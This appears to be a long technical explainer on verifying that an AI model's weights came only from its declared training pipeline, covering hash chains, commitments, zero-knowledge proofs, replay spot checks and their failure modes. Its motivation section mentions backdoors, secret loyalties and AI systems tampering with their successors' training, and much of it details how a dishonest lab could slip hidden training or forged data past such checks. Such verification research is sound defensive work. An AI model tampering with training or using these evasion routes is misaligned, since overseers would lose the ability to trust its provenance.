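# Proving that an AI model came from its declared training pipeline and from nothing else

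## The claim, the pipeline and the cryptographic tools

A developer builds a large language model in stages. It gathers and filters text, trains a network to predict that text (pre-training), trains the network further on chosen examples (fine-tuning), and usually finishes by adjusting it towards answers that people prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF). The result is a file of weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model. Nobody can reliably tell from the file how the model was trained, so users have to trust the developer's account. Proving a model's training provenance means providing evidence that one exact set of weights came out of the declared stages and that no undeclared training went into it.

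Cryptographers call the party that makes such a claim the prover and the party that checks it the verifier. The prover is normally the lab. The verifier might be an auditor, a regulator or a customer. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) also considers countries that do not trust each other's statements about military AI. The paper assumes that the prover will lie only if it expects to get away with it, so a check can be useful even if it would miss some lies.

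The most serious reason for wanting a proof is that training can plant behaviour that testing does not find. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a trigger appears in its input, then does something harmful, such as writing insecure code. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, think that black-box testing (sending a model prompts and reading its answers) is unlikely to uncover a backdoor. A secret loyalty can be broader than a backdoor. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* uses the term for a model that someone has intentionally caused to advance a particular actor's interests without disclosing it. According to Kwon and colleagues, in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, models with downloadable weights can already be trained to have simple loyalties that escape black-box audits. Banerjee and Aarne's list of possible culprits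 includes foreign intelligence services, employees, executives who can override security controls, and AI systems that tamper with the training of their successors. In several of these cases the lab is also a victim, so it has its own reason to want the proof.

Misreporting is a more common reason for wanting such proof. In March 2026 the coding company Cursor released a model without mentioning that it had built it on Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model. This came out only after Kimi employees examined the model, and a Cursor co-founder then called the omission "a miss" (The Decoder, *Cursor quietly built its new coding model*, 2026). A month later two committees of the US House of Representatives wrote to Cursor's parent company to ask about its use of Chinese models (Jones, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*, 2026), but they will again have to rely on the company's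 own account. Aguirre and Millet, in *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (2024), expect even well-meaning labs to under-report how much unplanned training went into a product. Liu and Sharma, in *Training Witnesses* (2026), worry about researchers who train on the test questions without saying so.

A proof of provenance does not show that the declared training was harmless. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. If those documents are in the declared dataset, the declared pipeline did produce the backdoored model, and every provenance check passes. The verifier still gains a fixed dataset and a fixed list of steps to search, and good reason to think the cause of the backdoor is in them.

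### The pipeline as a composition of functions

The claim becomes precise once each stage is a function and the pipeline is a composition of them:

M = RLHF(FineTune(PreTrain(W₀, Filter(D))))

The innermost function, Filter, takes the raw data D and returns a cleaned dataset, F. PreTrain takes F and the initial weights W₀, normally random numbers generated from a seed, and returns the weights W₁ of a base model. FineTune takes W₁ and returns W₂, and RLHF takes W₂ and returns M, the released model. FineTune and RLHF also need other inputs, including example dialogues, prompts, people's choices between answers, and often a separate reward model that scores answers. The formula omits these inputs because they are part of each function's definition.

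An inserted step is an extra function somewhere in the expression. If the lab really computed

M = RLHF(FineTune(X(PreTrain(W₀, Filter(D)))))

and declared the formula without X, the claim is false, however small the change that X made. On this point a proof has to be stricter than ordinary disclosure. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard of what developers publish, counts as a stage each identifiable step that makes a substantive change to the model, in the wording that *What Carries Forward?* (2026) reproduces, and it accepts that developers draw the boundaries differently. Where the boundaries fall hardly matters for a proof either, provided that the stages join up with no gap. The word "substantive" does matter, since a lab could decide that a short undeclared fine-tune was not.

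PreTrain is a mathematical function only if the same inputs always give the same output, so the stage specification must fix everything that could affect the result. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) lists six kinds of information to record: the data and how the run sampled them, the training code, the software environment, the hyperparameters and random seeds, the type of chip and its drivers, and metadata such as checksums of the logs. The specification should also include any helper models. A reward model affects every RLHF update. A model that writes synthetic training text can pass its traits to another model derived from the same base, even when the text looks innocuous, which is why Banerjee and Aarne want a record of which model generated each sample.

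The OLMo 2 models, from the Allen Institute for AI, are open enough to show what this involves in practice. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes the mid-training stage of the 1B model, which follows 4 trillion tokens of pre-training (a token is a word or a piece of one). The stage consists of 23,852 updates, each on 512 chunks of 4,096 tokens, about 50 billion tokens in all, while the learning rate falls linearly to zero. To repeat it, the experimenters needed the starting checkpoint, the recipe, the exact data order that seed 42 gives, and the optimizer state, which is the running averages that the training algorithm keeps for each weight and uses to size the next change. The institute also released runs with seeds 666 and 42069, so "the mid-training stage of OLMo 2 1B", with no seed named, could mean any of three runs. The experimenters then replaced some of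 the chunks with ones containing their own documents and kept the rest of the official data. If they had not disclosed the replacement, it would have been a clear example of an undeclared change inside a stage.

Even a complete specification may not determine the weights exactly. Choi and colleagues point to irreducible hardware noise, which makes two runs of the same training produce different weights. The claim about a stage's output then has to accept any output within a stated tolerance of what the specification gives, so an undeclared change smaller than the tolerance goes undetected. Liu and Sharma try to avoid the problem by packaging each update so that it replays exactly.

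### The cryptographic tools

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, 256 bits long for the common function SHA-256. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single bit gives an unrelated one. Because there are more possible files than strings, some different files must share a hash. The security of nearly everything below depends on the assumption that nobody can find two such files. Liu and Sharma include this assumption in their description of the attacker. Weight files are large enough that hashing them can slow training. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) addresses this by splitting each block of weights into chunks, hashing the chunks in parallel on the graphics chips, and then hashing the ordered list of results.

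A Merkle tree hashes each item in a collection, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash, the Merkle root, is left. This allows a shorter proof of membership than a flat list does. To show that a document belongs to a corpus of about a million (2²⁰), the prover supplies the document and 20 other hashes (640 bytes), and the verifier recomputes the path up to the root. A plain Merkle root gives no equally short proof that a document is absent, which is a limitation when the prover must show that nothing else was used.

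A commitment lets the lab fix a file now and reveal it later, or never. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) gives the two properties a commitment needs. It must be hiding, meaning that it reveals nothing about the file, and binding, meaning that the lab cannot later open it to a different file. A bare hash is binding, but it does not hide a file that the verifier can guess, because the verifier can hash the guess and compare. The usual remedy is to mix in a random string before hashing and disclose that string when opening the commitment.

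A digital signature ties a record to whoever vouches for it. The signer creates the signature with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. Nobody without the private key can produce a valid signature on a new message. Tan and colleagues sign their six kinds of claim together with the hash of the finished model, so that a user can confirm that the claims refer to the exact bytes they have. The signature doesn't prove that the claims are true, because a lab can sign false statements.

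A transparency log is a public record that its operator can only add to. Everyone sees the same entry and can tell that it was there before a certain date. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) suggests logging the hashes of the training datasets before training starts, which stops a lab from declaring a more presentable dataset afterwards.

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement about hidden data is true. Balan and colleagues list three requirements: an honest prover can always convince the verifier of a true statement, no prover can convince the verifier of a false one (in practice, except with a tiny probability called the soundness error), and the exchange reveals only that the statement is true. For a training stage, the statement might be "I know starting weights, final weights and data that open these commitments, and this training procedure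 turns the starting weights into the final ones". The statement needs the words "I know" because proving that such weights and data exist would not show that the prover has them. Balan and colleagues give the example that anyone can prove by counting that SHA-256 has collisions among 257-bit inputs, without having found one.

Attestation shifts trust to hardware by having a chip sign a statement about which program it ran and on what inputs. Aguirre and Millet built a demonstration, for fine-tuning only, on the Trusted Platform Module, a security chip found in most servers. The system records hashes of the firmware, bootloader and critical system files as the machine starts, then binds the training procedure and data to the resulting weights. Software engineers use "attestation" more loosely for any signed statement about how a file was made, as do Tan and colleagues.

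### Consistency, execution and identity

A lab that publishes its training records may be trying to support any of three claims: that the records agree with each other, that the recorded stages took place, or that the model in use is the one in the records. Evidence for one of these claims does not support the others.

Agreement between records is the easiest to achieve. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), on further training of the DeepSeek-V4 models, describes a chain of manifests that runs through continued pre-training, fine-tuning, file conversion, deployment and benchmark evaluation. Every stage leaves a manifest beside its output and a copy in a central registry. The manifests help engineers trace where a model came from, and the second copy helps if the registry goes down. But the same stage produces both copies, so a false manifest would still match its duplicate. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026),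 which proposes a hash-linked ledger of training steps, states that its checks cover the integrity of the recorded evidence and do not verify that the training was carried out correctly.

Evidence that the stages took place has to come from the computation itself, through replay of recorded steps, a zero-knowledge proof or attested hardware. Balan and colleagues point out that even a perfect proof of training confirms only that such a model exists. Aguirre and Millet describe how an auditor could correctly certify one model while the provider deploys another, with no way for users to tell.

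Liu and Sharma's security theorem separately bounds the chances of two failures. In the first, a verifier accepts a record containing *k* or more false updates. In the second, it accepts a record in which every update is true but the final weights presented are not among those recorded. Balan and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no system covering the whole route from raw data to a user's answer.

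### A worked example

Take the four-stage pipeline above and write c(X) for a commitment to X. The lab keeps one record per stage:

| Record | Specification | Input commitment | Output commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Filter | s₁ | c(D) | c(F) |
| 2. PreTrain | s₂ | c(F), c(W₀) | c(W₁) |
| 3. FineTune | s₃ | c(W₁) | c(W₂) |
| 4. RLHF | s₄ | c(W₂) | c(M) |

It chains them by computing, from a public starting string h₀,

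hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, specification, input commitment, output commitment)

where H is a hash function. Because each hᵢ depends on the one before, nobody can edit record 1 without changing h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄. The lab publishes h₄ in a transparency log. A verifier can then make five checks:

- Recomputation: every hᵢ follows from its record, and h₄ matches the log.
- Linking: every input commitment repeats an earlier output, apart from D and W₀, which come from outside.
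- Start: W₀ is what the declared program generates from the declared seed.
- Execution: each stage, run on its committed inputs, gives its committed output.
- Release: the weights in the verifier's hands open c(M).

Suppose the lab adds an undeclared fine-tune before the first stage. Filter handles only data, so the earliest weights the lab can tamper with are W₀. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes this case, in which a developer trains on privately scraped data and then on the declared data. The lab commits to the doctored weights as its W₀, and everything it records afterwards is true, because pre-training did start from those weights and did produce W₁. The recomputation, linking, execution and release checks all pass. Only the start check fails, because the seed gives different weights. Choi and colleagues warn that testing whether W₀ looks random is not strict enough to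 replace this check, so a sound scheme has to derive W₀ from a seed that the prover could not choose to its own advantage. When a pipeline builds on someone else's model, W₀ is the final output of another pipeline, and the start check compares it with that pipeline's last record. If Cursor had published a chain of its own training, Kimi K2.5 would have been its W₀.

If a lab inserts undeclared training between two stages, its records will normally fail either the linking check or the execution check. Suppose it secretly trains W₁ into W₁′ and begins the declared fine-tuning from W₁′. If it enters c(W₁′) as the input of record 3, linking fails because record 2 ends in c(W₁), and the verifier can detect the mismatch by comparing the two strings. If it enters c(W₁), the link holds, but execution fails on record 3 because fine-tuning W₁ does not give W₂. If it changes the output of record 2 to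 c(W₁′), execution fails on record 2. The lab could avoid these failures only by finding other data that lead to the same weights through honest training, and Choi and colleagues count a protocol as valid only if the prover cannot do this. Proofs that cover each stage in isolation have no linking check, and Balan and colleagues found that few existing systems connect the output of one step to the input of the next.

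Extra training inside a stage does not show up in the table. The lab adds or swaps some batches during pre-training and commits truthfully to the W₁ that results. Only the execution check can fail, and only if it covers the affected updates and the specification fixes the order of the data. In a stage like OLMo's, the lab could hide a change in any of 23,852 updates. The natural response is to keep a record for every update, which turns one long stage into many short ones. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) does this. Each new hash covers the previous hash, the change to the weights, the learning rate and a commitment to the batch, and a zero-knowledge proof accompanies each step. The 23,852 hashes would take up less than a megabyte, but storing the weights would take far more space. At four bytes per weight, saving a copy of a billion-weight model after every update would take about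 95 terabytes, before counting the optimizer state. Banerjee and Aarne expect storage to be a major bottleneck for records this detailed.

The last possibility is a fine-tune after RLHF, which turns M into M′. All four records are true and the start is clean, so every check passes except the release check, which fails because M′ does not open c(M). A verifier who has the weight file sees this at once, but a customer who reaches the model only through the developer's servers has no file to hash and so sees no check fail. The release check can also fail for an innocent reason, because converting a model to another file format changes its bytes. *SLAI T-Rex* lists conversion as a separate stage, which gives the converted file a record to match.

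A verifier who has only the chain, and can only recompute the hashes and check the links, cannot tell an honest chain from an invented one. A lab can take any files, call them D, F, W₀, W₁, W₂ and M, write four plausible specifications, fill in the table and compute h₁ to h₄. Recomputation passes because the lab used the same formula as the verifier, and linking passes because the lab copied each output into the next row. If M is the real released model, the invented chain also passes the release check. Choi and colleagues give the crudest version, a transcript that declares the finished weights to be the initial ones. The forgery takes only the computation needed to hash a few files. Logging each record during training makes it harder to invent the history afterwards, though a lab that plans ahead can log false entries on schedule.

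The two remaining checks are the start check, which takes little computing power, and the execution check, which takes far more. The brute-force way to check execution is to rerun the whole training, and Choi and colleagues estimate that a government auditing this way would need as much computing power as all AI developers combined.

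## What can be proved about a chain of training stages in principle

A verifier who has convincing proofs for every stage of a pipeline still has to combine them into a statement about the released model. A short induction shows when this is possible.

### Composing the proofs of single stages

In a chain of n stages, specification i defines a function fᵢ. The commitments c₀, c₁, …, cₙ are to the successive files, from the raw data to the released weights. The proof for stage i shows that the prover knows files x and y such that x opens cᵢ₋₁, y opens cᵢ, and y = fᵢ(x). Other inputs, such as W₀ or a reward model, are part of the specification.

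The file x₀ opens c₀, and the first proof shows that x₁ = f₁(x₀) opens c₁. If cᵢ₋₁ holds the true output of the first i − 1 stages, then cᵢ holds the true output of the first i stages. The proof for stage i shows that cᵢ holds the output of fᵢ on some file that opens cᵢ₋₁, and binding prevents the prover from opening cᵢ₋₁ to any file other than the one that stage i − 1 produced. By induction, the final commitment cₙ holds fₙ(…f₂(f₁(x₀))…), the output of the whole declared chain.

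The induction works only if each proof shows that the prover knows the files, not just that suitable files exist. Otherwise, two neighbouring proofs could be about different files with the same hash.

Each proof also has a soundness error εᵢ. If the verifier accepts everything but the final commitment is wrong, at least one stage's false claim passed its check. The probability of this is at most ε₁ + … + εₙ, plus the negligible chance that the prover broke a commitment. This bound holds even if the errors are not independent. For four stages with an error of 2⁻⁴⁰ each, the sum is 2⁻³⁸. For one proof per update in the OLMo stage, which has 23,852 updates, the sum at the same error is about two in a hundred million.

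Incrementally verifiable computation avoids the need to check 23,852 separate proofs. Each new proof covers one more step and also shows that the previous proof was valid, so the last proof covers the whole history. *Zecale* (2020) traces the idea to work by Valiant in 2008. The security of this method is harder to establish than that of separate proofs. The usual argument that the prover knows the whole history extracts the files for the last step from the prover, then those for the step before, and so on, and each extraction may need a constant factor more computation than the one before. *Breaking the O(√n)-Bit Barrier* (2020) therefore states its existence result for computations of logarithmic depth. A line of 23,852 updates is far too deep for that, but a tree that combines proofs in pairs has only 15 levels. The soundness proof in *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation*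 (2026) goes through the computation one position at a time, like the plain induction, and shows that neighbouring records agree except with negligible probability.

Balan and colleagues treat linking as a separate problem because two true proofs may not be about the same committed file. Proof systems of this kind work with whole numbers, so they round the weights first, and a system for training may round them differently from a system for answering users. The lab then also has to prove that both sets of numbers represent the same model. Balan and colleagues think this is possible but are not sure that it would be efficient. Even opening a commitment inside a proof can take a lot of computation. *Artemis* (2024) gives the example of TLSNotary, a protocol for proving what a website sent, which recomputes SHA-256 inside the proof. This takes so much computation that the protocol commits separately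 to selected parts of the site, which uses more storage and gives users less choice about what to disclose later.

Balan and colleagues advise against a single proof of the entire pipeline, even though it would need no links between stages. Engineers might have to redesign it for each architecture and data format, and training would have to be proved again every time a user wanted a proof of an answer. They propose instead that each stage verify the commitments it receives, do its work, commit to the results and prove that it did all of this correctly.

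In *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026), the trainer commits to short segments of a training run, and a verifier replays a random few. As the paper points out, the protocol doesn't require the segments to join into one run that ends at the submitted model, so a trainer could commit to segments of one run and submit the model from another. Comparing the committed hashes would close this gap and take far less computation than replaying segments.

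### The arithmetic of spot checks

The sum of errors is useful only if every error is small, and replaying a random sample of steps can leave a very large one. If a record contains k false steps and the verifier checks each step independently with probability p, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a verifier checks each step with probability p = 1%, its chance of catching at least one false step is 1% when a stage contains one, 63% when it contains 100 and 99% when it contains 459. A stage with a single false step therefore has a soundness error of 0.99, and adding the errors of two or more such stages gives a bound above 1, which guarantees nothing. Liu and Sharma's soundness theorem has the same form, although its proven chance of catching a false update may be lower than the checking rate.

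Nguyen and colleagues tested a version with a fixed number of checks. They trained networks of 100,000 to 500,000 parameters and fabricated the last 10%, 30% or 50% of some runs. With ten segments checked, at most 35%, 3% and 0.1% of these runs should pass in theory. The measured rates were 31–49%, 2–4% and zero. The worst case was an image classifier with 10% fabricated, where 22 of 45 runs passed. In 21 of those, none of the ten segments checked came from the fabricated part. Catching 95% of runs with 10% fabricated would require checking 29 segments.

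These figures hold only if the trainer commits to the whole run before learning which steps the verifier will check. If the verifier reveals its draws one epoch at a time, a trainer who has seen all ten can safely fabricate the rest. A lab that could quietly discard failures could also cheat by retrying. A record with 459 false steps passes 1% of the time, so the lab would need about 100 attempts. For this reason, Liu and Sharma count an abandoned run as a rejection.

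Sampling works well against a lab that skips much of the training, because that leaves many false steps. A lab that wants to plant something in the model may need far fewer. Nguyen and colleagues consider a trainer who tampers with one segment to insert a backdoor, and put the chance of detection at 1.5–12% in their runs. Suppose a lab adds 250 malicious documents, the number in the Anthropic experiment, to the OLMo stage. If each document fits in one chunk and goes into a different update, a verifier who replays 1% of updates has a 92% chance of catching the lab. But each update has room for 512 chunks, so the lab could put all the documents into one update and cut that chance to 1%. The experiment does not show, however, that a backdoor planted that way would survive the remaining training.

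The worst case for random sampling is when the lab disguises a whole training stage as one update. Suppose the lab takes the weights after update 10,000, trains them for a week on undeclared data, and records the result as the output of update 10,001. The record contains only one false update, however long the hidden training took. The verifier has to replay 99% of the updates, chosen at random, to have a 99% chance of finding it.

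So a sound scheme needs a check that covers every step. A proof for each update would provide one. Measuring how far each update moved the weights takes less computation, and a week of hidden training passed off as one update would normally move them much further than a real update does. Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, repeat an earlier suggestion that verifiers replay the largest updates. A lab could spread the hidden change over many updates of normal size, but it would then have many false steps, and random sampling would work again. Neither measuring updates nor random sampling reliably detects hidden training whose total effect is no larger than that of an ordinary update.

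### Tolerance and forged data

Replay also needs a rule for when two results count as the same. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured how much honest results differ. They trained four models with 1,601 to 5.7 million parameters, recomputed the recorded steps ten times, and took the largest distance between the recorded and recomputed weights. This distance was never much above 10⁻⁶ in 32-bit arithmetic, but it reached 6 × 10⁻⁴ in bfloat16, a less precise format that speeds up training.

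Deterministic settings eliminated the difference when the hardware and software were the same. With the same settings, moving a small image model between two types of graphics card produced a difference of about 10⁻⁶. A verifier who set the tolerance at 10⁻⁸, the normal level for that model on one card, could reject an honest lab that had used the other.

Whatever tolerance ε the verifier picks, the lab may record any weights within ε of the correct ones at every step. The induction then proves less. It shows that the final weights lie at the end of a path on which each step was nearly right, and they may still be far from the weights that the specification would have given. If one update can stretch an existing difference by a factor of up to L, the difference after T updates is at most

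ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵀ⁻¹)

If L = 1, the bound is Tε. If L = 1.001 and there are 23,852 updates, it is about 20 trillion times ε, which is too large to be useful, though the real drift may be much smaller. Training can also shrink differences. *The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) proves that, under strong convexity and some further conditions, replacing a training example with one that has a nearly equal gradient leaves the final weights within the original small error. Strong convexity means the loss is shaped like a single bowl, which is not true of large neural networks.

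A loose tolerance can let fabricated training pass. The 22nd run that passed in the *SciCheck* experiment contained a checked segment in which the trainer had computed only 35 of 50 steps. The segment's error, relative to how far it should have moved the weights, was 0.58, below the tolerance of 0.65 for that model.

Tolerance also creates a more basic problem, because different data can give nearly the same update. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) introduced the term "forgeability" for this. Kong and colleagues say that dataset D′ forges dataset D if, at every recorded step, some batch from D′ takes the recorded weights to within ε of the next recorded weights. The lab can then submit the true checkpoints with false data, and replay will accept the false history as well as the true one. Large batches make this easier, because an average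 over many examples depends little on which examples were used.

Kong and colleagues tried this on two standard image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10, using models of up to 5.75 million parameters. They produced an alternative training history that left out a given example for at least 98.8% of MNIST examples and 87.8% of CIFAR-10 examples. The method fails for some outliers because no other data push the weights in the same direction.

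Suliman and colleagues reply that such forgeries pass only if the tolerance is too loose. When they replaced a whole batch, the error was at least 10,000 times the honest error in 32-bit and float16 training, and about 100 times in bfloat16. The smallest errors came from replacing one example in a batch of 100 and training in bfloat16, and these were sometimes no larger than the honest error. A lab that wants to deny using a few documents would be making a similarly small substitution, so the result is reassuring only for larger ones.

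Dixit and colleagues explain why forging gets harder as the tolerance ε shrinks. For data with d dimensions, they show that the set of points that imitate a given gradient has volume at most of order ε^((d−r)/2), where r is the number of directions in which the gradient barely changes. If d − r is 100, a tolerance ten times smaller cuts the bound by a factor of 10⁵⁰. A forger therefore has to use atypical data, which an auditor might notice. But a tiny set may be enough, because a forger searches for suitable points instead of drawing them at random. The theorem also measures volume in continuous space, so it does not carry over directly to text, which is discrete.

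Exact replay does not check how the lab chose its training batches. *zkUnlearner* (2025) considers a lab that must remove some data and chooses batches from the remaining data that imitate the removed data. If the lab trains on those batches, every step passes verification at zero tolerance, yet the removed data still shape the model through the choice of batches. A sound scheme therefore has to take that choice away from the prover, for example by deriving the data order from a seed the prover does not control.

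### Fine-tuning integrity

A verifier may also ask how far a stage moved the weights, whatever happened inside it. Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Integrity*, define a proof of this kind. There is a trusted base model W₀ with commitment C₀ and a fine-tuned model W* with commitment C*. The verifier chooses a class F of permitted changes, and the prover shows in zero knowledge that it can open both commitments and that

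W* − W₀ ∈ F

Shang and colleagues call their constructions succinct model difference proofs. They apply them separately to each block of weights and cover three kinds of change:

- In a bounded-norm change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes is at most ε. The prover multiplies the changes by random signs, adds them up, and proves that the total is below a threshold. It does this 40 times with fresh signs.
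- A low-rank change is a sum of at most r simple matrices, each the product of a column and a row. This describes LoRA, a popular method of cheap fine-tuning. A rank-8 change to a 768 × 768 matrix takes 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824. The prover writes the change as a polynomial, and the verifier tests the claimed decomposition at a random point.
- In a sparse change, at most k weights differ. The prover commits to those changes, and random weighted sums over all the weights reveal any others.

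The proofs were 67, 2.2 and 15 kilobytes, whether the block had one million weights or 67 million. For GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model fine-tuned with rank-8 LoRA, the whole proof was 1.7 megabytes and took about six minutes to produce. The prototype simulates part of the cryptography, so its timings are better evidence of how proving time scales than of how long a real proof would take.

The norm test appears to be weaker than reported. Shang and colleagues say that it rejected 498 of 500 changes of size 1.5ε, but with their settings, their stated threshold is about 4.4ε. If a change of 1.5ε is spread over many weights, each random sum stays below that threshold about 99.7% of the time, and all 40 do so about 87% of the time, so most of those changes should have passed. A change would have to be nearly three times the limit ε before the test rejected it 99.5% of the time. The soundness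 proof has the same fault, since it uses a bound on how often the sums are large where it needs a bound on how often they are small.

Shang and colleagues also argue that short proofs are impossible for changes with no structure. They claim that if the policy allows arbitrary changes to a fixed fraction of the n weights, a non-interactive proof must have a length of order n, because a shorter proof would solve a communication problem with a shorter message than the problem requires. In that problem, Alice and Bob each hold a list, and Alice sends one message from which Bob must tell whether the lists differ in at most t places or in at least 3t.

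The argument has gaps. Alice holds only one of the two models, but the prover needs both. If Alice and Bob share random bits, a message far shorter than n is enough to tell a distance of t from a distance of 3t, and the known bound of order n applies to distances that are much closer together. The claim also covers only proofs that use no commitments and are secure against a prover with unlimited computing power.

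Under ordinary cryptographic assumptions, a general-purpose system can give short proofs without special structure. Groth16, the system the paper uses for comparison, proves the norm limit with a 192-byte proof. It takes about 11 hours for a block of 4,096 × 4,096 weights, while the random sums take 19 seconds, so the practical benefit of structure is shorter proving time.

### Harm within the permitted limits

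A low-rank change can be harmful. If a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W, adding a rank-one matrix abᵀ to W changes the output by a(b·x), which is zero when x is orthogonal to b and can be large when x points along b. Even a rank-one change can therefore leave the layer's output the same on most inputs and alter it sharply on a few, as a backdoor does. A sparse change can also be harmful, because limiting the number of altered weights does not limit how much each one changes.

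A limit on the norm of the weight change restricts harm more directly. Shang and colleagues note that a change of norm ε moves the output by at most Lε, where L bounds how strongly the output responds to changes in the weights. If Lε is too small to alter the model's answer to an input, the change is harmless on that input. But L is hard to bound tightly for a deep network, and ε has to be large enough to allow honest fine-tuning. In the GPT-2 run, the limit was 3.0 and the blocks outside the LoRA layers moved by 0.3 to 2.9, so an undeclared fine-tune could have made changes of the same size without exceeding the limit.

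The adversarial tests in *Fine-Tuning Integrity* all use changes that break the declared limit, so they do not measure how much harm a change within the limit can do. Shang and colleagues recommend testing the model's behaviour as well. Their proofs compare the model only before and after a stage. If the lab trains a rank-8 update on undeclared data, the proof is still valid because the result is still a rank-8 update. Such a proof can bound the change made by an inserted step, even a whole stage disguised as one update, but it cannot show that no step was inserted.

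### The undeclared branch

Even if every proof is exact, every link holds and the total soundness error is negligible, the lab can still copy W₂ and train the copy on something else to obtain a second model, N. The declared records remain true because they describe how M was made, and N was not used to make it. The proofs still apply for someone who holds the file for M, but a customer who uses the model through the lab's servers might be getting responses from N.

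A branch can also affect M without appearing in its history. The lab might train 1,024 models from different seeds, pick the one that best suits an undeclared purpose, and publish a perfect proof for that run alone. It would have declared all the training behind M, but not the 1,023 other runs it used to choose M. It could also use a hidden model to decide which documents to include in the declared dataset. *SciCheck* deliberately allows this kind of exploration. Scientists can try as many configurations as they like without recording them, then post a plan for the run they want verified. Nguyen and colleagues state that their framework does not verify how the scientist arrived at the plan.

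Fixing the seed publicly before training would prevent the lab from choosing among seeds, but the lab could still choose among datasets and settings. No proof about M's chain can rule out a branch, because making a copy leaves the original weights unchanged. To rule one out, the verifier would need an account of all the computing the lab did, including any on machines the lab never mentioned.

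## Re-running sampled steps of the training

Most practical attempts at the execution check rely on re-running a sample of the training steps. They differ in what the prover saves, who re-runs the steps, and how closely the results must agree.

### Proof-of-learning and the data trust

*Trusting What You Cannot See* traces spot checks on outsourced computing to work in 1999 on remote computers that might skip tasks or make up results. Jia and colleagues applied the idea to neural networks in 2021 to settle disputes over who owns a model, and called it proof-of-learning. The true owner can show a record of the training, and a thief should be unable to invent one without doing about as much computation as the training took. As Choi and colleagues point out, this protects only against forgers who want to save computation. A lab that is hiding data has already done the training and might be willing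 to do as much computation again to produce a false record.

*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* applied proof-of-learning to provenance in 2023. It proposed a public trust that would collect training data from the internet and license it to commercial developers for a share of their revenue. A developer could take the licence and still train on other data, so the trust would have to check that its data was used and that nothing else was. To check that its data was used, the trust would plant secret pairs of inputs and answers in it and later test whether the model had learned them. But a model trained on the trust's data and on private data would learn the planted answers too. To rule out other data, the developer would hand over a series of checkpoints, with the optimizer state at each one and a list of the data used to reach it. The trust would then:

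1. test whether W₀ looks like a fresh random start
2. choose some of the checkpoints
3. train from each chosen checkpoint to the next one, on the listed data
4. reject the record if any result is too far from the recorded weights

The list can refer only to the trust's own data, so an interval that used other data should fail to replay. According to the proposal, no method of choosing which intervals to replay had a formal guarantee. The trust, or a third party bound to secrecy, would also have to see the decrypted weights.

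Researchers later produced false records that passed the early schemes' checks, so designers stopped letting the prover choose the initial weights or data order.

### Proof-of-training-data

Choi and colleagues built that lesson into their 2023 protocol, proof-of-training-data:

1. The prover hashes every document in its dataset, joins the hashes together with a 32-bit number of its own choice, and hashes the result to get a seed.
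2. Public random-number generators turn the seed into the initial weights and the order of the documents. The prover sets aside the last documents in that order as a validation set, which the model never trains on.
3. The prover trains in that order and saves a checkpoint at regular intervals.
4. It gives the verifier the data, the code, the settings and the checkpoints.
5. The verifier recomputes the seed, the initial weights and the order. It then tests every segment between checkpoints for signs of the declared data, looks for unusually large changes in the weights, and retrains the segments that seem suspicious.

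Changing one bit of one document changes the seed, which changes the initial weights and the order of the training data. A prover that has finished training therefore can't easily find a second dataset that would produce the same weights in an honest run. The 32-bit number lets a lab run several experiments on one dataset, but it also gives a dishonest lab about 4.3 billion seeds to choose from.

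The test for declared data in step 5 uses the fact that a model briefly overfits to what it has just seen. Choi and colleagues measure how well weights W have memorised a document d by

M(d, W) = average loss on the validation set − loss on d

where the loss is high when the model predicts the text badly. They trained GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, for 18,000 updates and saved a checkpoint every 1,000. On average, memorisation of a segment's documents peaked at the checkpoint saved straight after that segment and then faded. They found the same pattern in the Pythia models, more clearly in the larger ones, although it seems to weaken near the end of training as the learning rate shrinks. Checkpoints that a prover makes up without training lack the peak. When the experimenters joined two different runs after the ninth checkpoint, memorisation of the earlier segments stopped abruptly at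 the join.

A variant of the test puts an upper bound on how much declared data the prover skipped. The verifier measures how much M jumps across the segment for each document, and finds the level that 10% of validation documents fall below. Skipped documents behave like validation documents, so about 10% of them fall below that level too. If the prover skipped a share κ of the segment, at least 10% × κ of the segment's documents should fall below it. A verifier who finds only 2% of the segment's documents below that level can conclude that the prover skipped at most about 20% of the segment.

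If the verifier samples 1% of the documents, these tests take 1.3% as much computation as the original training, not counting any retraining. Retraining one of the 18 segments in the GPT-2 run would add another 5.6%.

The protocol gives good evidence that the declared data was used but only limited evidence that nothing else was, because the verifier cannot measure memorisation of documents it has never seen. Choi and colleagues added undeclared text to one training segment, either 50% more of the same kind or 5% more in the form of code from GitHub. The memorisation test did not detect the addition, but the segment's weights had moved unusually far, and retraining confirmed the discrepancy. They concede that a modest addition to a few segments would go undetected, that a prover may be able to disguise the size of a change, and that the method cannot yet spot inserted backdoors.

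### Why two honest runs differ

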